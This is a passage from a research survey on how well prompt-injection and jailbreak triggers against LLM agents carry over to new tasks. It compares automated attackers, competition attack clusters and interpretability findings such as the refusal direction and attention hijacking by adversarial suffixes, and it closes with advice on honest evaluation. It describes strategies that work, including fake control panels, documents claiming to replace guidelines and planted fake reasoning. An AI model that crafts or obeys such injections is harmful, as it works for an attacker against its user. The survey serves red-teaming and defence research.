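Here $r^{\text{sec}}$ records whether the agent carried out the injection task, $r^{\text{util}}$ records whether it also completed the user task, and the other letters are weights. If every suffix in a group fails at both tasks, the first two terms are zero for all of them, but their comparison scores might still differ, say 0.2 for one and 0.7 for another, so GRPO can still rank them. The comparison helps most on hard targets. In the banking suite, removing it lowered the ASR from 36.6% to 25.0% on GPT-5-nano, but only from 97.7% to 95.1% on the more vulnerable GPT-4.1-nano.

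AutoInject's main result is an ASR of 58% on Gemini 2.5 Flash over 949 AgentDojo pairs, compared with 23.6% for the best handwritten template. However, the program runs a separate search for each pair, with up to 260 queries to the target, and stops early if the agent completes both tasks. Each suffix is tested only on the pair it was made for, so the 58% measures success on training tasks after many tries and doesn't show how well the suffixes work on held-out tasks. The same is true of the 48.0% on GPT-4.1-nano, the 11.5% on GPT-5-nano and the 12.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which covers only the banking suite.

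Chen and colleagues tested transfer in a separate experiment. They optimised suffixes against GPT-5-nano, selected those that had worked on five banking pairs, and reused them on other tasks and models. For comparison, they trained RL-Hammer against GPT-5-nano on 114 banking pairs and used it to generate a new text for each test pair. One test combined a single injection task with each of the 16 user tasks in the banking suite, and the other used eight pairs from all four suites.

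| Target | 16 banking pairs, AutoInject | 16 banking pairs, RL-Hammer | 8 pairs from four suites, AutoInject | 8 pairs from four suites, RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | **45.0% ± 9.2** | 22.9% ± 2.9 | **48.3% ± 6.5** | 25.0% ± 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% ± 5.8 | 4.2% ± 5.9 | **20.0% ± 11.4** | 4.2% ± 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% ± 3.1 | 2.1% ± 2.9 | 15.0% ± 8.5 | 4.2% ± 7.2 |
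| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% ± 3.6 | 0.0% ± 0.0 | **55.8% ± 14.1** | 0.0% ± 0.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | not reported | not reported | 10.0% ± 7.0 | **25.0% ± 0.0** |

Bold marks a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. AutoInject has three such wins in the test across suites, although the paper's text reports four. The percentages are consistent with an average over all five suffixes, so they probably estimate how well a typical suffix works, not whether at least one of the five does.

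Only the GPT-5-nano row changes the tasks while keeping the same model. In that row, suffixes that had succeeded on their original tasks worked on 10% of the new pairs. The other rows also change the model, yet all four rates across suites are higher. Presumably those models are easier to attack on these pairs, by enough to hide any effectiveness the suffixes lost in the transfer.

The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are stranger. A suffix from banking had a success rate of 1.7% on other banking tasks and 55.8% across the four suites, although it should do better in banking. The single injection task in the banking test must have been unusually hard for this model, or the eight pairs unusually easy. The plain instruction succeeded on only 0.5% of the full benchmark with this model, which suggests that the suffixes raised the success rate, but it is hard to be more precise with eight pairs.

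RL-Hammer's 25% success rate on GPT-5-nano comes from succeeding on both banking pairs and failing on all six pairs from other applications. A trained attacker can therefore overfit just as a string can, even when it writes a new text for each task.

The suffixes that worked across suites also interfered more with the user's task. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 75.0% of the eight user tasks without an attack and 37.5% with AutoInject's suffixes. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 50.0% and 6.7%. In the test with one injection task, completion mostly stayed closer to its usual level. A real victim might notice that the assistant is no longer completing their tasks, so an ASR that ignores the user task may overstate how effective the reused suffixes are.

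An odd pattern, a repeated exclamation, appeared in several of the transferred suffixes and worked on up to 70 pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 7% of the full benchmark. Chen and colleagues link it to the examples in the attacker model's prompt, so finding it in separate searches does not independently confirm that it exploits something general.

### Five templates on unseen tasks

*AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing fixed texts. It borrows from fuzzing, the practice of testing software with many altered inputs. The program starts with a collection of handwritten templates, and a helper model shortens, expands, rewords or combines them. The program scores each template by its success rate, with a bonus for succeeding on tasks where all the others had failed, and uses the scores to decide what to alter next. The experimenters then tested the five best templates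 on tasks that the search had not used.

They did this on AgentDojo and on VWA-adv, a benchmark for web-browsing agents. Both experiments also include results for handwritten attacks on the same two sets of tasks, so readers can account for differences in difficulty.

| Benchmark and model | Tasks | Handwritten attacks | AgentVigil | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, o3-mini | Used in the search | 38% | 71% | 33 points |
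| AgentDojo, o3-mini | New | 34% | 65% | 31 points |
| VWA-adv, GPT-4o | Used in the search | 36% | 60% | 24 points |
| VWA-adv, GPT-4o | New | 44% | 59% | 15 points |

On AgentDojo, the templates lost six points on new tasks and the handwritten attacks lost four, so most of the drop probably comes from harder tasks. On VWA-adv, the templates lost only one point, but the handwritten attacks gained eight on the same tasks, so the templates' advantage shrank by more than a third. With about 100 tasks in each VWA-adv set, chance alone could produce a change of this size. Relative to the handwritten attacks, the AgentDojo templates carried over better, even though their raw rate fell more.

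These results are limited evidence about a single trigger for three reasons. A task counts as broken if any of the five templates works, so the best template could have succeeded on as few as 13% of the new AgentDojo tasks or as many as 65%. Besides the attacker's goal, the templates have slots for the user's task and the model's name, which an attacker must know if they have to fill them in. Finally, Wang and colleagues split the pairs within each AgentDojo suite at random, so nearly every new pair probably shares an injection task with the search set, much as in RL-Hammer's split.

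On the new AgentDojo tasks, the templates found on o3-mini succeeded less often than the handwritten attacks against some other models. Their success rates were 19% with GPT-4o and 4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 25% and 8% for the handwritten attacks.

### Reusing a library of strategies

In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) built PIMiner, which reuses stored advice on how to write attacks when it faces new tasks. Its language-model agents share a library of text files. Each file describes one strategy, with a general template, examples, the kinds of task and model it suits, and the conditions under which it has failed. For a new task, one agent picks the three most relevant files. Another writes an attack, looks at the result and tries again, up to ten times. After a whole set of tasks, a third agent updates the library. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024) had earlier used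 a library of strategies for jailbreaks and tested it on an unseen collection of requests.

PIMiner built its library by attacking four models on 20 AgentDojo pairs and 20 scenarios from a public competition. The tests used 30 other AgentDojo pairs and the competition's other 21 scenarios.

| Target model | In the training set? | Success within ten tries, AgentDojo | Success within ten tries, competition scenarios |
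|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 86.7% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 53.3% | 61.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 40.0% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 3.3% | 4.8% |

PIMiner can therefore attack new tasks on new models, with the clear exception of Claude Opus 4.5. But each success may come from a text that the attacker corrected up to nine times for that task. The test tasks are new to PIMiner's library, but the attacker also keeps a running summary of its earlier attempts on the test set, which helps it attack later tasks.

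PIMiner better isolates the library's effect by giving it to PAIR, a simpler method that refines one attack at a time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the attacks and GPT-4o-mini as the target, the library raised success on the 21 scenarios from 14% to 52%, or from about three to eleven. The test set is small, but both runs had the same attacker model and the same ten tries. Useful knowledge about attacks therefore seems to carry over between tasks and between attackers, even if no single attack text does.

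Developers can use general attackers of this kind to find weaknesses before release. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes one such attacker. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI trained it against varied defending models that were learning at the same time. This training rewards the attacker for adapting when old attacks stop working, so its success would be especially weak evidence that a fixed trigger would work on new tasks.

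### What contestants reuse

The largest collections of attacks written by people come from competitions. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes an early competition in which about 2,800 people wrote 600,000 prompts for ten challenges, mostly to make a model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more realistic contest with 13 models and 41 scenarios, in which agents called tools (18 scenarios), wrote code (15) or operated a computer through its screen (8). To win, an entrant had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in the final reply to the user.

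The 464 entrants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were 4.8% for tool use, 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding. These figures count every exploratory attempt, including those that entrants never submitted for judging. This is one reason the entrants' 1.0% success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 should not be compared with PIMiner's 28.6% on its first try, although the PIMiner paper makes that comparison.

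These results show the difference between an attacker who can succeed on many tasks and a single text that can. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than 90% of attempts failed, but the entrants together found working attacks for all 37 scenarios in the main rounds. On Claude Opus 4.5, they did so for 13 of the 37.

To look for texts that worked in many scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues turned every successful attack into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. They linked any two attacks whose lists had a cosine similarity above 0.8 (the maximum is 1) and treated each connected group as a cluster. They kept the clusters that spanned at least three scenarios.

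| What the texts in the cluster have in common | Scenarios | Models | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simulated world with a fake control panel | 21 | 9 | 63 |
| A formal document that claims to replace the usual guidelines | 8 | 5 | 11 |
| Rules that use lines and emojis to look important | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Invented ethical modes that govern how to read the rules | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Harmless material followed by commands | 3 | 9 | 19 |

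One person wrote all 63 texts in the largest cluster and changed little between them. Their average similarity is 0.92, although the harmful action differed from scenario to scenario. The shared wording works on about half of the scenarios and on nine models, which makes it close to a universal trigger.

However, the table counts only successes. An entrant who tried edited copies of a template 14 times in each scenario, with only a 5% chance each time, would expect to succeed in 51% of the scenarios, or 21 of 41. A template that works on the first try in half of the scenarios and never in the rest could produce the same count. We would need the number of failed attempts to tell these cases apart. The five clusters also contain only 117 texts, which is less than 5% of even the 2,679 successful attacks that Dziemian and colleagues selected for a benchmark. We don't know whether the other texts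 would work across many scenarios, because nobody tried each of them in every scenario.

Dziemian and colleagues also sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful, which plants fake reasoning for the agent to adopt as its own, worked in 4.3% of attempts, not much above the overall rate. The three best strategies differed between tool use, coding and computer use, with only one strategy appearing in more than one list. *SoK* (2026), a later classification of prompt injections, observes that nearly all of the 27 describe how to write an injection. Such advice can be followed on any task but may work in only some applications.

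### What selection does to the data

When Dziemian and colleagues reran the 2,679 benchmark attacks on 15 models, many failed even on the model they had originally succeeded against. The rerun success rate was 50% or more on the Claude and GPT models, so many of the original successes on those models could still have been luck. A collection of successful attacks includes the lucky successes but not the unlucky failures, so on average its attacks will succeed less often when rerun, even on the same task.

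The reruns changed the model but kept the scenario, so they measure cross-model transfer. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks on Qwen3 VL, an open model, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues infer that attacks on well-defended models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. That is plausible, but an attack that beats a well-defended model should also tend to beat less well-defended ones, whether or not they share the same weakness.

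The public can download only 95 of these attacks. They succeeded against Qwen but did not transfer to any closed model, which is presumably why it seemed safe to release them. Anyone who studies transfer with this set alone will find that attacks on Qwen don't transfer to closed models, because the organisers selected attacks that didn't. The labs have the attacks on their own models, and the British and American government institutes for AI security have the full data.

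Entrants could also see the conversation up to the injection, and they knew the exact action the agent had to take. If a template failed in one scenario, they could adjust it and try again, or they could reuse a text that had worked on another model. If an entrant practised on all 41 scenarios, none of them is a held-out test of that entrant's template. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that reusing texts across models may inflate transfer, and that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results.

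Prize rules also affect the texts people write. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest on AgentDojo pairs that paid $200 for the shortest successful text on each challenge, and a rival could take over the prize by finding a shorter one. This encourages people to cut every word that a particular pair doesn't need, including words that might have made the text work elsewhere. Winning texts could therefore seem specific to one pair even if earlier, longer versions worked on many.

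Repeated contests could provide a cleaner test. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe has continued through several rounds in 2026, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). They had planned new scenarios for each round. The organisers could keep the simulated-world template fixed, changing only the injection task, and run it once in every new scenario, with the plain instruction as a comparison. The template's author could not have practised on those scenarios, and the results would include failed attempts.

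## Evidence from inside the model on why some triggers generalise

A trigger that works on new tasks may exploit a weakness those tasks share. Its success rate doesn't show how it does this, but the model's internal computations could. If the weakness is general, successful triggers should act through the same mechanism, and a measure of that mechanism should predict which triggers will work on tasks that weren't used to find them. Intervening on the mechanism should also block many triggers at once without degrading the model's performance on ordinary inputs. Research on jailbreak suffixes provides some evidence for each of these predictions, mostly from small open models.

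### The refusal direction

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and updates them layer by layer. *Attention* is the part of each layer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked in the activations for a signal that leads to refusal. They ran chat models on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, averaged the activations for each group, and took the difference:

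$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

This gives one candidate direction in activation space for each layer and each token position after the instruction. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions. When they removed this direction throughout the computation, all 13 models they tested, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, refused harmful requests far less often. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one for the physical benefits of yoga.

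Arditi and colleagues then examined a universal suffix for Qwen 1.8B Chat, using 128 harmful requests. Without the suffix, the activations just before the answer pointed strongly along the refusal direction. A random suffix of the same length left this signal high, while the adversarial suffix brought it close to its level for harmless requests. The eight attention heads (separate attention units within a layer) that contribute most to the refusal direction normally draw on the harmful instruction, but they drew more on the adversarial suffix when it was present.

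This is a plausible way for a suffix to be universal, because suppressing one signal would weaken refusal of any harmful request. However, the analysis covers one suffix on one small model, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge. Their results on a standard set of 159 harmful requests also hint at this explanation. On the five models with both figures, removing the direction succeeded about as often as a GCG attack applied to all requests alike, with rates of 22.6% and 20.0% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, and 79.2% and 73.3% on Qwen 7B. The match could be a coincidence, since removing the direction worked on 79.9% of requests to the same Llama model when the developer's standing instructions were left out.

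Developers had only fine-tuned some of the 13 models to refuse, while others had gone through preference optimisation. Meade and colleagues found models of the second kind much harder to attack with suffixes. Both groups have a refusal direction, so its absence can't explain the difference. It may be harder to find a text that suppresses the direction in the second group.

Later research suggests that a single direction is too simple an explanation of refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, describes two findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals,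 including those made for safety and those made because the model lacks an ability. Their directions differed, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too many harmless ones. A suffix might therefore suppress a core that all refusals share, or only the part that matters for some kinds of request.

### From the suffix to the last template tokens

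Explaining why some suffixes generalise better than others requires comparing many of them. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) compared 1,200 on Gemma2-2B, a small chat model from Google. They ran GCG 300 times, each time for a single AdvBench request, and also kept texts from intermediate steps, so the 1,200 suffixes are not independent.

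They combined every suffix with 741 harmful requests, 520 from AdvBench and 221 from StrongReject, a harder set. A classifier graded each response from 0 to 1, and a grade of at least 0.65 counted as a success. The *universality score* of a suffix is its success rate over all 741 requests. The search targeted only one of these requests, so the score almost entirely measures success on new requests, although some AdvBench requests closely resemble each other. Most suffixes succeeded on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest on 20% to 60%.

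To find out how the suffixes work, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention between selected parts of the text. The most important path led from the suffix to the last template tokens, the markers that the chat software places between the user's message and the model's answer. Blocking this path made nearly every attack fail, whereas blocking the paths from the suffix to other parts of the text caused only occasional failures.

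Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether the path matters only because it produces the opening words of a compliant answer, the effect Wang and Qi's single-request suffixes appeared to exploit. They wrote a compliant opening into the answer themselves, then blocked the path. For most suffixes, blocking it still defeated more than 60% of the attacks, so the suffix must do more than produce the opening.

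They also tried the reverse experiment on 300 pairs of attacks, each a failed and a successful attack on the same request. They copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, leaving the failed prompt unchanged. In most cases the model then complied. What happens at these few tokens is therefore nearly always necessary for this kind of jailbreak, and usually sufficient.

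### Dominance and universality

The next question is how much of the information arriving at the last template token comes from the suffix. In a given layer, let $y_i$ be the contribution of token $i$ to the output of attention at that position, and let $y$ be the sum of all the contributions. The *dominance* of a group of tokens $T$ is

$$D_T = \frac{\big\langle \sum_{i \in T} y_i,\; y \big\rangle}{\lVert y \rVert^2}.$$

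The dominance of a group of tokens is its share of the total, counting only the part that points in the same direction as the total. The shares of all the tokens add up to 1. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the total is (2, 0), of which the suffix contributes (1.6, 0.5), the harmful request (0.1, −0.3) and everything else (0.3, −0.2). The dominance of the suffix is 1.6 × 2 / 4 = 0.8, and that of the request is 0.05. Ben-Tov and colleagues say that a part of the text *hijacks* the context when its dominance is much higher than that of the other parts.

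In the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes had more than one and a half times the dominance of any other kind of suffix tested, including random words, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreaks. In successful GCG attacks, the harmful request contributed very little.

Ben-Tov and colleagues then averaged the dominance of each suffix over a set of harmful requests to get its *hijacking strength*, and compared this with its universality score. For 350 suffixes on Gemma2, the rank correlation in layer 20 was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). They picked the most predictive layers using ten requests and found similar values on 20 others. For 100 suffixes on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation in layer 21 was 0.62 (interval 0.46 to 0.74).

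Measuring hijacking strength does not require the model to generate an answer, and a similar relationship appears when the measurement uses only one request. The relationship also appears among attempts that the model refused, so hijacking strength does not just reflect which attacks succeeded. A general weakness should allow roughly this kind of prediction, but a correlation of 0.55 means that one ranking accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the other. The most universal suffixes all had very high hijacking strength, so strong hijacking may be necessary but not sufficient for a suffix to work on many requests.

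### Strengthening and suppressing the mechanism

To test whether hijacking causes universality, Ben-Tov and colleagues strengthened it in one experiment and weakened it in another. In the first, they added a term to GCG's loss that rewards hijacking, while still optimising each suffix for a single request. In the second, they left the suffixes unchanged and weakened the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's message to the template tokens. This second intervention doesn't require detecting a suffix, so a developer could apply it to every message.

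| Model | Mean universality, ordinary search | Mean universality, hijacking rewarded | ASR, no suppression | ASR, hijacking suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 11.2% | 20.9% | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 9.5% | 60.0% | 23.7% |

Rewarding hijacking raised universality on all three models. On Llama-3.1 it rose by a factor of about 4.5, which the paper rounds to five, but the average suffix still failed on more than 90% of requests. Universality improved little on Qwen2.5, where ordinary suffixes already generalised fairly well.

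Ben-Tov and colleagues also compared these suffixes with one optimised on ten requests together, which takes as much computation as ten separate searches. On Llama-3.1, 63% of the single-request suffixes had a higher universality score than the shared one, but on Gemma2 only 6% did. Evidently, a search over one task can also find a trigger that generalises, if it favours a mechanism that operates on other tasks too.

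Of the results here, the suppression results come closest to stopping many triggers at once. The attack success rate started at 60% because Ben-Tov and colleagues chose 1,500 prompts of which 60% were successful attacks. Suppression cut that rate by more than half on every model, with a modest loss of performance. Accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, fell by no more than one percentage point, and the share of answers that a judge preferred to those of a reference model fell by no more than 2.2 points.

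However, the suffixes in this test came from searches against the undefended models. An attacker who searched with the suppression switched on might find suffixes that spread their influence over more links or work through another path. Yang and colleagues' audit of defended models showed how misleading it can be to test a defence only with suffixes found without it. The drop in ASR is good evidence that existing GCG suffixes share a mechanism, but weaker evidence that the defence would last.

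### Predicting success on a particular request

Hijacking strength describes a suffix as a whole. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a given suffix would work on a given request. On each of four models, they used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 trials per model.

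Their main predictors use the refusal direction $v$. If $a_p$ stands for the activations after request $p$ alone, and $a_{ps}$ for those after the request with suffix $s$, the *suffix push* is

$$\Delta_{ps} = \langle a_p, v \rangle - \langle a_{ps}, v \rangle.$$

A large value means the suffix moves the activations far away from refusal. The other two predictors are how strongly the request activates the refusal direction without the suffix, and how far the suffix moves the activations at right angles to that direction.

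Ball and colleagues put all three into a logistic regression that allowed for differences in how easy the requests were and how strong the suffixes were. Suffix push had a clear positive effect on all four models and was the strongest predictor on three. With the other predictors at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen2.5-3B and 2.9 on Llama-3.2-1B. That would raise a 10% chance of success to about 70% on Qwen and 24% on Llama. On Vicuna, the strongest predictor was how much the request activated refusal on its own. Movement at right angles to the refusal direction mattered less, and its effect was positive on two models and negative on the other two.

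Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests, by itself, accounted for less than 5% of the variation in success on any model. Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimised for but succeeded on others. These results count against the idea that suffixes generalise only to requests that resemble the original. They don't show how much near-duplicates inflate the scores on AdvBench, because Ball and colleagues used a different list, with requests from ten categories of harm.

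Suffix push is better for describing a suffix's effect than for predicting whether it will work on a new request, because computing it requires running the model on that request with the suffix attached. An experimenter who has done that could just let the model answer. A suffix that gets the model to comply will also tend to weaken the refusal signal just before the answer, almost by definition. Ben-Tov's measure is more useful for predicting success on new tasks because it needs only a few requests to rank suffixes for hundreds of others.

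Changing the search provided some causal evidence. On Llama 3.2, adding a reward for suffix push raised the ASR from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but the two strongest settings lowered it to about 1%. A reward for movement at right angles raised the ASR from 1.5% to 2.7% (from 29 to 53 successes in 2,000 trials). Ball and colleagues chose the best settings using these same results, so the true gains are probably smaller. Rewording requests had only a slight effect. Versions that activated the refusal direction more strongly were somewhat harder to jailbreak, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

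### Other triggers and other attacks

Hijacking may be limited to suffixes from GCG and similar searches. Subhash and colleagues earlier checked whether a trigger for a sentiment classifier drew an unusual share of the model's attention, and found no conclusive evidence that it did.

Two examples from Subhash and colleagues also complicate their geometric account, in which a trigger lies close to the wanted text in GPT-2's internal space. Triggers optimised for text against vaccination and for the flat-Earth theory lay close to sentences on both sides of those subjects, and the model sometimes generated the opposite view. The triggers had apparently captured the topic better than the attacker's goal. Subhash and colleagues also rearranged the four words of another trigger, and only six of the 24 possible orders still produced coherent text of the wanted kind, so being near the right topic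 is not enough. They caution that their method, which compresses hundreds of dimensions into fewer, may give an incomplete picture. The method also provides no measure that predicts success on new tasks, and GPT-2 had no refusal training for the triggers to overcome.

The strongest evidence that jailbreaks don't all work through one mechanism comes from Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, and ran them on five open models. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that use the activations at the end of a prompt to predict whether the attack will succeed. On attack methods seen in training, the probes were right in at least 70% of cases on every model and more than 80% on three, compared with 50% for guessing.

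Kirch and colleagues then held out each of the ten most successful methods in turn. Accuracy on the held-out method typically averaged below 70% and was often worse than guessing, except on a model without safety fine-tuning, where it was consistently higher. They conclude that different methods exploit different features. Using a probe to guide changes to the activations made the models more or less likely to comply, so the features affect behaviour.

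But a probe could also fail on a new method because it has only learned to recognise the methods in its training data and how often each one works. That could be enough to do well on those methods, because their success rates differed widely, ranging on one model from a median of 26% to more than 90%. Kirch and colleagues accept that universal features may exist that their probes can't detect.

Their results are compatible with Ben-Tov's, because suffixes from one search method can share a mechanism that handwritten jailbreaks use much less. The lower dominance of handwritten jailbreaks supports this. The readable triggers that TAP produces may well resemble handwritten jailbreaks more than they resemble GCG's gibberish.

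### One model's weakness

Gupta and colleagues show how much an attack that directly alters a network's internal representations can depend on the details of that network. Suppose one network represents an input $x$ as $\phi(x)$ and outputs $w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network represents the same input as $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and uses the weights $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two networks give identical outputs for every input, so any attack on the input works equally well on both. But adding $\delta$ to the representation changes the first network's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$.

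These two changes can be completely different. If $Q$ is a random rotation in 3,000 dimensions, the best attack on the first network has, on average, about 1.5% as much effect on the second. It is also as likely to push the second network's output the wrong way as the right way.

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on language models with *soft prompts*, which are sequences of adjustable vectors (80 in this case) placed before the request. The vectors need not correspond to real tokens. The team optimised each soft prompt on some AdvBench requests and tested it on others. Results on the original model varied widely from run to run. Even the soft prompts that worked well there were almost always useless on independently developed models, but they often worked just as well on other versions fine-tuned from the same Llama 3 model. The internal representations of those versions had a cosine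 similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independent models.

A text suffix is an attack on the input, so it can transfer more easily, but the hijacking it causes still depends on a particular model's attention weights. Ben-Tov and colleagues found strong hijackers on both Gemma2 and Qwen2.5, using suffixes optimised on each model. Two models can therefore have the same kind of weakness even if exploiting it takes a different suffix for each, which may be why Meade and colleagues saw such inconsistent transfer between models. In Ball's experiments, suffixes transferred better from Llama 3.2 to Qwen than in the reverse direction. Suffix push helped predict success from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, but too few transfers from Qwen to Llama 3.2 succeeded to identify any predictor.

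### What carries over to prompt injection

Arditi, Ben-Tov, Ball and Kirch all studied requests for harmful content. A prompt injection may instead contain a harmless instruction that the model has no reason to refuse. For example, an agent would readily email a greeting to a stranger if its user asked, so suppressing the refusal direction should not make it more likely to obey planted text with the same instruction. The direction becomes relevant when the injected task is itself harmful, such as sending a phishing link. A trigger may then need to overcome refusal as well as draw the model away from the user's task.

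Hijacking is more likely to carry over, because it concerns the competition between parts of the input, but that competition is different in prompt injection. A jailbreak suffix displaces the request at the template tokens, yet the model still has to fulfil that request and can read it again while writing its answer. An injection trigger has to weaken the influence of the user task without weakening that of the injection task. It is also in a less favourable position, because text planted in an email or a web page usually has other material after it, whereas Ben-Tov's suffixes came immediately before the template tokens.

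Some injections probably don't need hijacking. Ben-Tov and colleagues' comparison suffixes included ordinary commands, such as an order to begin the answer with a greeting, and these had much lower dominance than GCG suffixes. An agent that obeys a planted instruction with no trigger may be treating it much like any other instruction. Some of Pasquini and colleagues' triggers imitate the tags that mark the start of a user's message, and these might work by making planted text look as though it came from the user.

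These explanations could be tested with the same tools. An experimenter could measure how much each of several triggers like Pasquini's reduces the dominance of the user task on one set of task pairs. If hijacking explains why the triggers generalise, those that reduce this dominance most should also succeed most often on pairs where both tasks are new, and restoring the user task's influence should make them fail.

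## How to measure generalisation honestly

Researchers can easily overstate how well a trigger works on new tasks. They have tested triggers on tasks that resemble the training tasks, compared sets of tasks that differ in difficulty, and judged whole methods by only a few searches. Most of these errors have simple remedies, though some require a lot of computation.

### Split the tasks before pairing them

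Splitting a suite's task pairs at random can produce a test set with almost no new tasks. AgentDojo's banking suite has 16 user tasks and nine injection tasks, which make 144 pairs. If a random half of these go into the training set, the chance that a given test pair's user task never appears there is about 0.3%, and the chance for its injection task is far smaller. More than 99% of the test pairs would therefore combine two tasks that the search had already used in other pairs. The random splits used to test RL-Hammer and AgentVigil have this problem.

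Biologists have made the same mistake. In *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, Park and Marcotte (2012) tested seven methods for making predictions about pairs of objects, such as whether two proteins interact. They sorted the test pairs by whether both proteins, one or neither had appeared in the training data, and every method performed significantly differently across the three classes. In random splits, both proteins had appeared in the training data in over 99% of test pairs. Park and Marcotte put that share at only 19.2% among the roughly 241 million possible pairs of human proteins, with one such protein in 49.2% of pairs and none in 31.6%.

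The loss can be large. *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences* reports results for a later method on the same yeast data. The score is the probability that the method ranks a random interacting pair above a random non-interacting one, so guessing would give 0.5. The method scored 0.82 both in a random split and when both proteins were familiar, but 0.62 with one new protein and 0.61 with two. A single new protein removed more than 60% of its advantage over guessing. The ranking of methods can change too. *SPRINT* compared five methods on Park and Marcotte's data, and two that did almost as well as the leader on familiar proteins fell behind a third method on new ones.

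Triggers may lose less than this, because a 30-token text can store less about particular tasks than a trained program can about proteins. The same classes of test pair are still useful, though. Park and Marcotte recommend reporting four separate scores when the two members of a pair differ in kind, as a drug and a protein do. *On protocols and measures for the validation of supervised methods* also divides pairs into four groups, and warns that a single score from randomly chosen pairs is usually too optimistic. User tasks and injection tasks differ in kind too, so the four scores correspond to the first four overlap categories.

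The remedy is to split the user tasks and the injection tasks separately, then form pairs within each split. This uses up tasks quickly, especially if the experimenter also wants a validation set for choosing among triggers. Suppose the 16 banking user tasks are split into eight for training, four for validation and four for testing, and the nine injection tasks into four, two and three. That gives 32 training pairs, eight validation pairs and only 12 test pairs in which both tasks are new. Another 40 pairs have one new task, and the remaining 52 go unused because they pair a validation task with a training or test task.

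### Tasks that only look new

A split by task does not help if both sides contain rewordings of the same task, as happened with AdvBench's near-duplicate requests. The experimenter should group similar tasks first and put each whole group on one side of the split. Agent tasks that need the same tool call belong in one group even if their wording differs, such as two injection tasks that send money to the attacker's account with different payment references. Tasks generated from a common template also belong together.

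The text around the injection can overlap as well. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that adapts injections to a particular agent and its defences. A language model revises each injection over six rounds, given only the number of user tasks that each version hijacked. Each run covers one injection task and one place for the text, such as a bill or a hotel review, and scores each version on all the user tasks that lead the agent to read that text. An injection that works for several of these user tasks may still depend on the wording of the bill. Johnson's trigger for stealing login details did much worse on new pages. Held-out user tasks should therefore lead the agent to other documents, or the experimenter should report that the document stayed the same.

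### Rotate the held-out suite

A single held-out suite is only one example of a new application, however many pairs it contains. That application may also be unusual, like Hofer's choice of Travel, where the plain instruction almost never succeeds.

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* shows how much the choice of held-out suite can affect the result. Its injections were fixed, placed in tool outputs and not fitted to any suite. Averaged over 13 models, their attack success rate was 10.2% on Workspace, 38.7% on Banking, 42.8% on Travel and 58.2% on Slack. An experimenter who held out only Workspace could easily mistake its difficulty for overfitting, and one who held out only Slack might miss real overfitting.

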